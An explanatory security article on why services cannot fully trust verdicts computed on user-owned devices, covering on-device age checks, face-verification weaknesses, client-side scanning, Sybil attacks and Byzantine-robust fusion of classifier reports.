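# Trusting results computed on devices an adversary controls

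## Relying on a result from a device the adversary controls

Many computer systems send a computation to a machine that someone else owns and act on the answer it returns. This is cheap and can keep personal data on the device that collected it. But the machine's owner can change the input data, the program or the answer, and the system that relies on the answer receives nothing else.

This happens in otherwise unrelated settings. Some apps estimate a user's age on the user's own phone and send only the result to a website. Volunteer-computing projects such as SETI@home collect results from strangers' home computers. In federated learning, many devices each compute a change to a shared machine-learning model from their own data, and a central server combines the changes. Sensors in a network send their local decisions to a fusion centre, which combines them into one. A customer who rents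 graphics cards, or pays for answers from a hosted AI model, mostly trusts that the provider ran the program it sold rather than a cheaper one.

### The model, and three questions about an answer

A server sends a program f, sometimes with an input x, to a client. The client should compute f(x). It sends back a value y, and the server acts on y. (The client, then, is the device that does the computing. Much of the cryptographic literature uses the word the other way round, for the weak machine that asks for help.)

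Suppose a website has to keep minors out. Its app contains a classifier f, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The phone's camera takes a photo x, f labels it "adult" or "minor", and the phone sends the label y to the website's server. The photo never leaves the phone. Three things can go wrong with the label, and people often confuse them.

The first is input authenticity, which means that x is what it is supposed to be, in this case a live picture of the person holding the phone. Suppose a fifteen-year-old points the camera at a photograph of an uncle. The app is intact, the classifier correctly labels the uncle an adult, and the message arrives unchanged, but x is not a live picture of the fifteen-year-old.

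Computation correctness means that y equals f(x) for the agreed program f and some input x. Suppose the fifteen-year-old looks straight into the camera, but has replaced the classifier with one that outputs "adult" for every image. The picture is genuine and the program's output reaches the server unchanged, but the program that ran wasn't f.

Output integrity means that the server receives the result the program produced. Here the camera and the classifier both work correctly, and the classifier outputs "minor". But one altered line of code between the classifier and the app's networking code changes the result to "adult".

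The definition of correctness only requires that the result be correct for "some input". Any working age classifier returns "adult" for many photographs, so the claim that f(x) = "adult" for some x is always true. The server learns something from the claim only if x is fixed, for example because the server chose it. A volunteer-computing project hands out the data itself, so it doesn't have to worry about whether the input is authentic. The age-checking website does, because only the phone's owner sees x.

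Correctness also depends only on the value the client sends, however the client produced it. A client that guesses "adult" without running anything has sent a correct y if the guess is right. If the server can compare the y it received with f(x) for a known x, it catches both the replaced classifier and the altered line of code, so many techniques treat those two failures as one.

When the client has to show that y is correct, it is the prover and the server is the verifier, though the roles can be reversed. The verifier's check is complete if honest results pass, and sound if false results pass only with a small, stated probability. A server that accepts every result has perfect completeness but no soundness, which is roughly true of a website that accepts whatever word the phone sends.

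### Attackers on the network and attackers at the endpoint

The obvious first response is to encrypt the connection. Whether that helps depends on where the attacker sits.

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes the usual assumptions of internet protocol designers. They assume that the machines at the two ends have not been compromised, but that an attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them and can read, delete, alter or forge any packet, including packets that seem to come from a trusted machine. Cryptography works well against this attacker. It provides data integrity, meaning that the data received is the data sent, and peer authentication, meaning that the machine at the other end is the intended one. If the operator of a café's wireless network tries to change "minor" to "adult" in transit, the altered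 message fails its integrity check and the server discards it.

If the attacker is the phone's owner, the owner can change the answer to "adult" before the phone encrypts it. The server then decrypts exactly what the phone sent, and the phone's identity is genuine, so both guarantees hold even though the answer is false. Rescorla and Korver call protection against a compromised end machine "extraordinarily difficult" and settle for protocols that contain the damage. In a 2019 draft for the same standards community, Arkko argued that a threat model limited to communications was becoming outdated.

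Researchers in software protection, by contrast, assume a "man-at-the-end" attacker, who has full control of the system on which the software runs (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*). Such an attacker can pause the program in a debugger, run it inside an emulator or on a custom operating system, and read or rewrite its internal state while it runs. Familiar examples of such attacks are cheating in multi-player games and removing copy protection.

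Signing the program f does little to stop a phone's owner from faking its result. A publisher's signature on f lets the phone confirm that its copy came from the publisher, but this check runs on the phone, so the owner can remove it or run another program that uses the same protocol. Having f sign its own output doesn't solve the problem either. The signing key has to be on the phone, so the owner can copy it or, more simply, leave it in place and have the signing routine sign the word "adult".

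The remaining option is to hide the code, so that the owner cannot find the key or the line worth changing. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard to understand, slows attackers down, but De Sutter and colleagues hold that current practical protections cannot prevent attacks completely, and that an attacker with enough time and resources will always succeed. Defenders aim instead to make the attack cost more than it earns. It is hard to establish how well any given protection does this. Of the 571 papers on obfuscation and code analysis in the survey, only seven both proposed a new technique and tested it against the countermeasures an adversary might adopt next. The survey leaves out work that deals purely with tampering, so it applies only indirectly to the fifteen-year-old's altered app, though someone who wants to change a program usually has to understand part of it first.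 *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020), which covers the wider field, likewise describes obfuscation, anti-debugging and remote attestation (a signed statement about which software a device is running) as protections that do not aim to stop such attacks completely.

The effort of taking an app apart seems to give the age check especially little protection, because one skilled person can do the work once and give the modified app to everybody. A fifteen-year-old who would gain little from spending a week on that work can then get past the check with almost no effort. Shipping differently scrambled copies to different users limits this kind of reuse, which is one reason defenders do it.

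The server receives messages but cannot observe the machine that sends them. Another program on the same phone, with the same keys, could send anything f could send. The grounds for trusting y must therefore come from something the owner can neither access nor imitate. The server might get the answer from a second source, recompute it, require extra evidence that nobody can feasibly produce for a false answer, or rely on a secret locked in hardware, if the hardware really keeps its owner out.

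### Output attacks beside adversarial examples and data poisoning

Security lists for machine learning include attacks on output, but mostly those by the network attacker. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), published by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, splits a generic system into nine components and lists 78 risks. First in its top ten are adversarial examples, which are malicious inputs, often normal inputs with very small changes, that cause a model to give a wrong answer. Data poisoning, the manipulation of the data a model learns from, is second, and output integrity is tenth.

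The three attacks affect the age check differently. With patterned glasses that fool the classifier, the picture is live, f runs and y arrives intact, but y is wrong because f misjudges the face. Poisoned training data also leads to a wrong y even though the agreed program runs faithfully, because the program itself is bad. Someone who edits the output doesn't need f to make any mistake, so a more robust classifier, the usual remedy for adversarial examples, gives no protection against this attack. This attacker also needs no knowledge of machine learning.

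Two of the Berryville entries come close to the problem of the untrusted client. The entry on direct output attacks describes an attacker who "tweaks the output stream directly", most commonly by getting between the output and its receiver. It adds that opaque models make this easier to hide because people use their output with little scrutiny. The other entry covers data integrity in systems whose components are spread across the internet, where an attacker in the middle can tamper with whatever goes to and from a remote component. Both entries place the attacker between two honest parties. In discussing inputs, however, McGraw and colleagues recognize that the attacker may be the person being assessed, such as a loan seeker or someone being authenticated. If that person also owns the device that runs the model, they can change the output directly and don't need to manipulate the input.

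The analysis also offers no controls for output, the only one of its nine components without any, and its classification of known attacks has categories for manipulating data, inputs and models but not outputs. A reviewer in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog remarked that the analysis had not been applied to data flows as it had to components. An altered answer is a fault in a data flow, so this omission may partly explain the gaps in the coverage of outputs.

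OWASP (2023), an open community that publishes security guidance, gives the attack an entry of its own in a draft list of ten machine-learning risks. An "output integrity attack" is one in which the attacker modifies a model's output in order to change its behaviour or harm the system that uses it. The example is a hospital: someone gains access to the output of a diagnostic model and alters the diagnoses, and patients receive the wrong treatment. For that hospital the recommended remedies are sensible. They fare worse when the owner of the client is the attacker:

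- Digital signatures on results, and encrypted channels, fail for the reasons already given.
- Checking results for unexpected values finds nothing, because "adult" is a perfectly ordinary value.
- Tamper-evident logs reveal later changes to a record. If the client writes the log, the record is false from the start.
- Monitoring at the server keeps some force. A phone that produces forty "adult" verdicts in an hour looks odd, whereas a phone that lies once looks like any other.

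Later guidance also emphasises protecting data in transit. RAND, a research organisation, lists encryption of data in transit among the controls that mitigate OWASP's output attack. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers tampering with a live model's input and output logic, and gives protection against a man-in-the-middle attack as its example of a suitable control.

### Who might send a false answer

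The server's options depend a good deal on why the answer is false. Some clients return a wrong y unintentionally, because a graphics card overheats or a memory chip flips a bit. Unrelated faults like these seldom produce the same wrong answer on two machines.

The owner of a lazy client wants the payment or the credit without doing the work, and doesn't care what y is as long as it passes. If 95 per cent of a website's visitors are adults, a client that always answers "adult" is right 95 per cent of the time without ever running the classifier. The owner benefits only by skipping the work habitually, so occasional checks with a penalty attached can make the expected loss larger than the gain.

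Other owners want a particular wrong answer. The fifteen-year-old needs one false "adult" and doesn't mind honest answers the rest of the time, so a clean record is little evidence that the one result that matters is correct. If several owners collude and their clients return the same false y, a server that treats agreement as evidence will be more confident in the lie than in an honest answer from a single machine.

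A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, including lies coordinated with other clients. The term comes from distributed systems theory and covers all the cases above. A method that withstands Byzantine clients therefore also withstands lazy and faulty ones, usually up to some limit on how many clients are bad, a limit that the next attack exploits.

### One owner posing as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in which one adversary poses as many separate participants. Spreading a server's trust over a hundred clients assumes that the clients are separate, but the server sees only identities. If one person controls sixty of the hundred identities, that person holds the majority.

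The server can try to detect one machine posing as many devices by demanding more work than a single machine could do, such as solving a hard computational puzzle for each identity by the same deadline. Douceur proved that this limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. An adversary with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the server is willing to admit can present ρ identities (rounded down). If the server has to admit old phones, a rented machine with two hundred times an old phone's power can pass for two hundred phones. The server must also send the puzzles to everyone simultaneously. Otherwise, the adversary can solve them one after another on the same hardware and register an unlimited number of identities.

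The scheme still fails if accepted participants can vouch for newcomers. If admission takes q vouchers, then q colluding participants can admit as many invented participants as they like. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a single weak machine can obtain |C|/q identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of honest participants. With 10,000 honest participants and 100 vouchers required, that is 100 identities. A system designed to tolerate false answers from a third of its identities would then tolerate only one dishonest machine in three hundred.

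Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a Sybil attack is always possible except under assumptions that no large system meets. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for such an authority to ensure that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, this requires a manual or in-person process, and someone also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

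Many systems implicitly rely on an authority, for example by counting network addresses or keys built into device hardware. These substitutes for an explicit authority can weaken for reasons unrelated to the system that relies on them. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified its members partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. A privacy feature proposed for the next version of the internet's addressing scheme would have removed much of that central control.

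## Classifiers that run on the user's own device

A service that runs its classifier on users' phones doesn't have to collect their faces or messages, or pay for the computing. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) explain that most face-verification software does a first check on the phone because checking every picture and video on a server would take huge resources and raise privacy concerns. Checking on the phone is also quicker, because the app can tell a user to hold still without first sending video over a mobile connection.

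The drawback is that the person whom the classifier assesses owns the machine it runs on, and often wants one particular answer.

### Where the owner can change a verdict

The owner can interfere with the sensor's input, the model file, the program's output or the message to the server.

The phone's owner can hold up a fake to the camera, such as a mask or a screen, or feed the app images that the camera didn't take. The server can't detect either attack if the phone sends only the result "adult". If the phone also sends the picture, the server can look for signs of a screen or a mask, and it may notice the same face on many accounts.

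The model is a file of numbers inside the app. The phone's owner can replace it, or copy it to another computer and try pictures until one passes. The server can't detect the copying or count the attempts. To check for a replaced model, the server could request a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, but a modified app can send the original file's hash while running a different model.

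If someone edits the classifier's output, the server still receives a well-formed message that appears to come from the ordinary app. The server could ask for more than the verdict, such as the model's confidence or running time. Odd values would expose some forgeries, but a careful forger can copy plausible values from an honest run.

The owner can also bypass the app and write the message directly. The server has the most evidence in this case: each message's arrival time, account and network address, and the number of similar messages that came with it. It can also send a random number with each request and require the answer to include it. This prevents anyone from reusing an old "adult" message, but the owner can still write a new false one that includes the number.

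### What researchers found in published apps

The model file is often easy to obtain. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from the Chinese and US markets and found that 41 per cent of those with on-device machine learning left their models unprotected. Many of the others had weak protection, such as one encrypted model shared by several apps, and the researchers recovered encrypted models without sophisticated analysis. Apps built on open-source models have no secret model to protect, and *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022) treats them as a potentially higher risk.

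These figures are old, and they measure secrecy, which is only part of the problem. Developers encrypt models largely to keep competitors from stealing them, and a phone's owner can overwrite a model's output even if the model stays secret. Secrecy still matters because someone with a copy of the model can search for inputs that fool it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* lists evading model-based authentication among the consequences of a leak.

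Zhang and colleagues tested the whole procedure of "cross-side" face verification, in which the phone takes the pictures and a server decides whether the face belongs to the account holder, rather than testing the model. Among 43,422 Android apps downloaded in May 2021, they identified 2,213 (5.1 per cent) that used it. It was more common in Xiaomi's app market (6.9 per cent) than in Google Play (0.6 per cent). About 95 per cent of the apps that used it relied on at least one of 14 ready-made libraries, so the researchers focused on those libraries. They analysed over 80 apps, and all were vulnerable to at least one of four kinds of attack.

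In eight of the twelve apps that the study describes in detail, an attacker could pass the liveness test (the check that a living person is in front of the camera) with one face and have the server compare a different face with its records. One financial app asked users to blink, but checked for the blink only on the phone. In theory, all twelve would also have accepted a good enough prepared video in place of the camera's. The 80 apps weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't show that all 2,213 were vulnerable, but the shared libraries make it likely that the faults were widespread. The developers have since fixed the flaws in the apps named in the study.

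The fixes were hard to get right, and WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, needed three rounds of them. Its developers first had the server check that the photos and a video from the phone showed the same face, but the server did not test whether the video was live. They then added a demanding liveness test on the server, which took a great deal of computing power, but the researchers got past it because the phone could still influence the test's settings. After the third round, the researchers found their attacks very hard to carry out, though still possible in theory with altered camera hardware. Each repair moved more of the work to the server, although the checks had been put on the phone to reduce the server's work.

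A newer study, *Living a Lie* (2024), took apart 18 mobile face-recognition libraries and again found several weaknesses.

### Age estimation in 2025 and 2026

Unlike cross-side verification, the newer age checks are designed so that the server doesn't receive a picture. In April 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, was testing such a check in some regions, using a supplier's face scan that ran on the user's device. Schneier (2025), in *Age Verification Using Facial Scans*, quoted the company's assurance that the check collected no biometric information, and looked forward to videos of people defeating the system with disguises.

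Discord announced worldwide age checks in February 2026. Users objected, and a data breach had already exposed 70,000 IDs (Ars Technica, *Discord faces backlash over age checks after data breach exposed 70,000 IDs*). Later that month, Discord postponed the launch and began requiring any partner that estimates age from faces to do so entirely on the device (Discord, *Age Assurance Update FAQ*). Persona, a supplier Discord had tried in the UK in January, didn't meet this requirement, and a Discord executive said the company had decided not to continue with it (Biometric Update, *Discord apologizes for Persona snafu, delays global age verification rollout*). The revised system launched on 22 September, with several options for users whom Discord can't automatically confirm as adults (Washenko, 2026, *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*).

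The age-check supplier k-ID told Ars Technica that Discord receives a pass or a fail, and that the only other data to leave the device are some performance metrics. Discord was testing a product from another supplier, Incode, in July. Incode also describes its output as a pass or a fail, but Salivio (2026) reports in *Incode launches on-device age checks for platforms* that the device also sends metadata for detecting tampering.

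Outsiders have claimed that the check accepts fabricated evidence, as 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reported.

The tampering metadata are the most interesting part of the design, because without them the server has nothing but a verdict and the circumstances of its arrival. They can expose clumsy forgeries. But they too come from the owner's device, so they have the same weakness as the verdict unless protected hardware vouches for them. A credit-card check, one of the alternatives that Discord promised, rests on firmer ground, because the evidence comes from a bank that the phone's owner doesn't control. (A parent's card may be lying on the kitchen table, of course.)

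### Client-side scanning

Client-side scanning software compares photos or messages on a phone with prohibited material, either before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them, and reports any match. The phone's owner may badly want it to report nothing, whereas in an age check the owner wants the phone to report something.

Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021, for photos being uploaded to iCloud. Child-protection organisations would supply hashes of known abuse images, which usually stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Apple would scramble the hashes with a secret key and put the scrambled list on every phone. For each photo, the phone would compute a hash, combine it with an entry in the list, and use the result to encrypt a "safety voucher" that was uploaded with the photo. Apple's server could open the voucher's outer layer only if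 the photo matched the entry. The phone would follow the same steps whether or not the photo matched, so it couldn't detect a match. An inner layer would stay locked until an account had about 30 matches, after which Apple's staff could look at low-resolution copies.

Hiding the result keeps the owner from checking altered versions of a picture until one no longer matches, but it doesn't ensure that the result is correct. A modified phone could compute the voucher from a photo of a cat and upload something else. Apple could detect this if it could read the upload, but then it could run the comparison on its own servers instead. If the upload is end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, Apple can't tell from the voucher whether it belongs to the photo. Even if the phone had to prove that the two matched, the owner could scramble the picture with a different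 program first.

An honest owner also can't confirm that Apple is searching only for abuse images, because the phone can't read the list or the result. This reverses the roles of prover and verifier, since the server makes a claim that the client can't check.

*Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers, argued that a scanner built to find abuse images could search for other material if a government demanded it. The paper also argued that putting a scanner on every phone gives attackers a copy on which to test ways of hiding prohibited pictures or making harmless ones match. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), its broadest objection was that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

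A classifier on the user's device gives an adversary a copy to practice against. Within weeks of Apple's 2021 announcement that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse images, outsiders had extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and made pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Apple said a second hash, computed on its servers, would filter out such fakes, so the deciding check would again have run on a machine Apple controlled. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

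The matter is still open in the European Union. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Commission proposed in May 2022 that authorities could order providers to scan, even on end-to-end encrypted services, but the European Parliament's November 2023 position excluded encrypted communications from such orders. A temporary regulation of July 2026 allows voluntary scanning until April 2028, but excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (Council of the EU, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The words "will be" extend the exclusion to communications that are not yet encrypted, which is when client-side scanning can take place. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the regulation rules out client-side scanning.

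Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent rules as well, but the Council's Irish presidency has proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a document leaked on 1 December 2026. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The Parliament wants targeted orders against suspects instead. The talks are due to end on 8 December, though Reuter considers this far from certain.

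In an open letter published the same day as the leak, 629 scientists and other experts opposed scanning on the device. Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* reports their argument that people can evade current detection methods and manipulate them to produce false accusations. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, holds that matching known images is effective and already in use. An official of the foundation said in TechRadar's *Chat Control* that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. These claims partly concern different people. Matching can find known images on the phones of people who never modify their software, but it tells the server little about an offender who does, because a phone with a disabled scanner sends the same message as a phone with nothing to report.

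### Why a correct answer can rest on a false input

Suppose that every verdict from the phone came with a perfect proof that y = f(x). (Cryptographers can construct such proofs, at a price.) The server could then rule out a replaced model and an edited output, but it still wouldn't know whether x came from a live camera. The argument goes as follows:

1. The classifier f receives an array of pixel values. It never receives a face.
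2. The owner can obtain an array that f labels "adult" from a live camera, from a stored file or from software that draws faces.
3. Whether y = f(x) depends only on f, x and y, and so does the proof. The history of x is not part of the statement.
4. The owner can therefore prove "adult" equally well whichever source the array came from, and the proof doesn't help the server to tell the sources apart.

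Put in terms of probability, let G mean that x came from a live camera and A that the server accepts the proof. Among phones that claim "adult", honest ones always pass, because the proof system is complete. Phones with a stored picture of an adult also always pass, because what they prove is true. Hence

P(G | A) / P(not G | A) = P(G) / P(not G) × (1 / 1).

If one in ten of these phones used a false picture, one in ten of the accepted proofs comes from a false picture.

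In a video injection attack, the app receives a prepared recording instead of the camera's stream. The classifier f runs correctly on the recording, so the proof is still valid.

f could include a liveness test, so that "adult" means "an adult who appears to be live". The owner must then find a recording that passes both tests. The server can make that harder by choosing a random instruction r, such as a number to read aloud, and asking for a proof of f(x, r), so that an old recording fails. The proof assures the server only that the liveness test ran. The protection comes from the difficulty of synthesising a suitable video in time, so it will weaken as video software improves.

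The same argument applies to location checks, so it doesn't depend on a weakness in machine learning. Suppose a betting company may serve only customers inside one country. Its app reads the phone's coordinates, and f returns "inside" if they fall within the border. A customer abroad supplies the coordinates of a street in the capital. The program uses only elementary geometry and returns the correct result for those coordinates, so the proof is valid.

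Location is in one respect harder to verify than a face, because a forged video may contain traces that a classifier can find, while a latitude and longitude contain none. The server has to look for other evidence, such as the network address or a login from a distant city ten minutes earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend such checks for face verification too. If the phone protects the customer's privacy by proving only that it is "inside", without revealing where, the server has less to compare with the earlier login.

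### Cameras that sign their pictures

The second premise might not hold with better hardware. Suppose the camera chip holds a secret key and signs each frame before any other software on the phone can access it. The phone must then prove that f labels x "adult" and that x carries a valid signature from a genuine camera. A stored file or a synthetic face has no such signature, so injected video fails as long as the owner can't extract the key.

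The camera has to sign a fresh random number from the server together with the frame, or the owner could reuse an old signed recording. Apps also tend to crop and shrink a picture before classifying it. The signature doesn't match the altered version, so the proof has to cover those steps too. Availability is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most mobile devices had no secure camera, and the developers they dealt with seldom chose that remedy.

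A camera that signs its recordings can also film a screen. The fifteen-year-old plays a video of the uncle on a good monitor and points the phone at it. The chip signs the recording, and every later step is correct. The signature shows that this sensor recorded this light at this time, but the server must still work out what produced the light.

Some phones can't reliably tell a face from a photograph of one. *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports laboratory tests in which the face recognition on several phones repeatedly accepted two-dimensional photographs. Depth sensors and random flashes of coloured light make phones harder to fool, but the program that interprets the readings still makes mistakes. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition*, a survey of attacks and defences, finds that the data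 for testing such programs have limitations, including demographic bias and controlled laboratory conditions.

Signed cameras would still be a real improvement. Injection software, like a modified app, spreads easily once someone has written it, whereas each person who films a screen has to set up the scene and get past the liveness test. The protection depends on how hard the scene is to stage, which may not be very hard for a teenager with a monitor and an adult willing to help.

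A signed satellite receiver has a similar limit. Someone can transmit fake satellite signals to it, or the betting customer can simply leave the phone with a friend in the right country.

### What the server gives up for privacy

The best reason for sending only a verdict is that a company can't leak, sell or hand over a picture it never had. This is especially important for faces, which, unlike passwords, people can't replace after a breach. Collecting pictures would expose all honest users to this risk to catch a minority who cheat. EFF (2026), a digital-rights organisation, opposes age-verification mandates altogether because they make people surrender sensitive information to use basic online services.

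The best argument for sending the picture is that nobody can audit a verdict without it. A server that has the picture can run f itself to determine whether the computation was correct. It can also apply a better liveness test later, look for the same recording under several accounts, and reconsider the case of an adult whom the classifier wrongly refused. If it receives only the word "adult", it can't estimate how often the check fails. This matters under laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act, which, as Salivio notes, requires "highly effective" age checks, because verdicts that the company can't test are poor evidence of effectiveness.

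However, giving up privacy improves security less than this argument suggests. The apps that Zhang and colleagues analysed sent faces to a server, and all of them were still vulnerable. Running the classifier on a server guarantees that y = f(x), but the service still has to check where x came from. For a chat service's age check, the case for keeping the picture on the phone seems stronger, because a leak would do lasting harm to many people and a determined teenager might get past either version. For opening a bank account, the case for sending the picture to a server is probably stronger, because customers have to identify themselves to the bank anyway, and an impostor who passes the check can borrow money in somebody else's name.

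## Combining verdicts from many classifiers when some of them lie

When many devices observe the same thing, a server can compare their reports, whereas it has little to compare a single phone's verdict with.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in radio networks. The licensed user of a channel, such as a broadcaster, is silent some of the time, and other devices may borrow the channel then. Each device listens and decides whether the channel is busy (1) or free (0). A device behind a hill may hear nothing, so all the devices send their verdicts to a fusion centre, which combines them. A device's owner who wants the channel can make the device report "busy" when the channel is free, so that the others stay off. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) treats such reports as a growing threat to networks that add reconfigurable surfaces to steer radio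 signals.

Someone other than the device's owner can be responsible for a false verdict. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) describes an attacker who poses as the fusion centre, accepts a sensor's true verdict, and sends the real fusion centre a false one in the sensor's name. The fusion centre can't distinguish this from a sensor that lies, and the same mathematics applies to both.

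### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose N classifiers each report 0 or 1. A classifier's detection rate, Pd, is the probability that it reports 1 when the truth is 1. Its false-alarm rate, Pf, is the probability that it reports 1 when the truth is 0. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) surveys rules for combining these reports. The simplest rules output 1 when at least k of the N classifiers report 1. Majority rule sets k just above N/2.

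The choice of k, the number of classifiers that must agree, determines which lies are easy. Suppose cars tell each other about pedestrians they detect. If one report is enough (k = 1), one lying car can make the others brake for a pedestrian who doesn't exist. If every car must agree (k = N), one lying car can hide a real pedestrian from the others. A majority rule makes both attacks harder, but only cars that can see the crossing can contribute. If three cars can see it, two liars among them can decide the result, however many honest cars are elsewhere.

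Majority rule also gives good and poor classifiers the same vote. The Chair-Varshney rule corrects this. The decision with the lowest expected cost compares the likelihood ratio, P(reports | truth is 1) / P(reports | truth is 0), with a threshold λ. The threshold depends on how common each state is and how costly each mistake is. If the classifiers err independently once the truth is fixed, the ratio is a product with one factor for each classifier, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum of weights:

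- a classifier that reports 1 contributes log(Pd / Pf);
- a classifier that reports 0 contributes log((1 − Pd) / (1 − Pf)).

The fusion centre decides 1 if the sum exceeds log λ. This is equivalent to the likelihood ratio test, so if the error rates are right, no other rule using the same reports has a lower expected loss.

With Pd = 0.9 and Pf = 0.1, a report of 1 has weight log 9, or about 2.20. With Pd = 0.6 and Pf = 0.4, the weight is only 0.41, so one good classifier outweighs five poor ones. A classifier that guesses at random has weight zero. If all classifiers have the same symmetric error rate, the two states are equally common, and the two mistakes are equally serious, the rule reduces to a majority vote.

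A classifier that is 90 per cent accurate but always flips its verdict has Pd = 0.1 and Pf = 0.9, so its report of 1 has weight −2.20. If the fusion centre had these error rates, it could reverse the verdict and lose no information. It usually doesn't have them, because the adversary chooses them and keeps them secret.

### How many liars make the reports useless

Let a be the fraction of clients that lie, and suppose the fusion centre has no idea which ones they are. Each liar runs the same classifier as everyone else and flips the result. The probability that a report is 1 is then

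(1 − a)Pd + a(1 − Pd) when the truth is 1, and
(1 − a)Pf + a(1 − Pf) when the truth is 0.

The difference between the two probabilities is (1 − 2a)(Pd − Pf). When it is zero, a report of 1 is equally likely whatever the truth is, so the fusion centre can do no better than guess from how common each state is. Any useful classifier has Pd greater than Pf, so the difference is zero only when a = 0.5.

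*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) obtains the same threshold from a more general attack. If liars turn 0 into 1 with probability p and 1 into 0 with probability q, the reports become useless when the fraction of clients that lie, a, reaches 1/(p + q). The smallest such fraction is 0.5, when p and q are both 1. If liars flip only half their verdicts, every client would have to lie to make the reports useless. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) finds that flipping every verdict does the most damage in large networks where fewer than half the clients lie.

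That isn't always true of small networks. If one state is much more common than the other, an attacker who doesn't know k may cause more errors by always reporting the rare state. With Pd = 0.9 and Pf = 0.1, Kailkhura and colleagues' conditions imply that this happens once the common state is more than nine times as likely as the rare one.

Liars who know the truth need fewer clients, because they never spoil an attack by flipping a verdict that was already wrong. They report 0 whenever the truth is 1, and 1 whenever it is 0. The probability of a 1 is then (1 − a)Pd in the first case and (1 − a)Pf + a in the second. These are equal when

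a = (Pd − Pf) / (1 + Pd − Pf).

For Pd = 0.9 and Pf = 0.1, the threshold is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. At that threshold, 44 of every hundred clients lie and about six of the 56 honest ones are mistaken, so the fusion centre receives roughly fifty right verdicts and fifty wrong ones. With poor classifiers (Pd = 0.6 and Pf = 0.4), the threshold falls to one client in six.

Both thresholds agree with a general formula in the spectrum-sensing literature, a = D / (D + D′), where D is Pd − Pf for the honest clients and D′ is the same difference for whatever information the liars act on. Liars with ordinary classifiers have D′ = D, and liars who know the truth have D′ = 1. *Robust detection in the presence of integrity attacks* (Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli, 2012) considers an attacker who knows the truth and every measurement, and identifies control of half the measurements as the critical case. With D′ =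 1, the formula also approaches one half as the honest classifiers approach perfection. Assuming that attackers know the truth is pessimistic, but it gives a designer a safe bound.

### Eleven classifiers under majority vote

If eleven independent classifiers are each 90 per cent accurate and none of them lies, a majority vote has a 0.0003 probability of being wrong, because at least six classifiers must err at once.

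Now suppose five of them flip every verdict. The six honest classifiers are each right with probability 0.9 and the five liars with probability 0.1, when a mistake and a flip cancel out. The vote is wrong if there are five or fewer right verdicts in all:

- No liar is right (probability 0.590), and at least one honest classifier errs (0.469). The product is 0.277.
- One liar is right (0.328), and at least two honest classifiers err (0.114). The product is 0.037.
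- Two or more liars are right, and the honest classifiers make correspondingly more errors. These cases add 0.001.

The total is 0.315. The same calculation for three liars gives 0.029.

| Liars among eleven | Wrong decisions if liars flip their own verdicts | Wrong decisions if liars know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 46.9% |

Three liars leave the vote more accurate than any one honest classifier, but multiply its errors by about a hundred. Five liars make it much worse than a single honest classifier, although they are still a minority. Five in eleven is 0.45, just above the threshold for liars who know the truth, and against them the vote is barely better than a coin toss. (It is slightly better because exactly five clients lie. The threshold assumes that each client lies with probability a, so that the number of liars is sometimes higher.)

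### Identifying liars over time

When the same clients report repeatedly, the fusion centre can do better by recording how often each one disagrees with the combined decision. If those decisions are mostly right, an honest classifier from the example disagrees about once in ten rounds, while a client that always flips its verdict disagrees about nine times. The fusion centre can then ignore clients that disagree often or give them less weight.

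Attackers can respond by lying only sometimes. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* allows for sensors that sometimes behave honestly to avoid detection. If an honest client is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a client that flips a fifth of its verdicts is wrong 26 per cent of the time. After ten rounds, the expected difference is 2.6 errors against 1, which is weak evidence of lying, but after a thousand rounds it is 260 against 100, which is overwhelming. Lying less often therefore delays detection, but also does less harm in each round.

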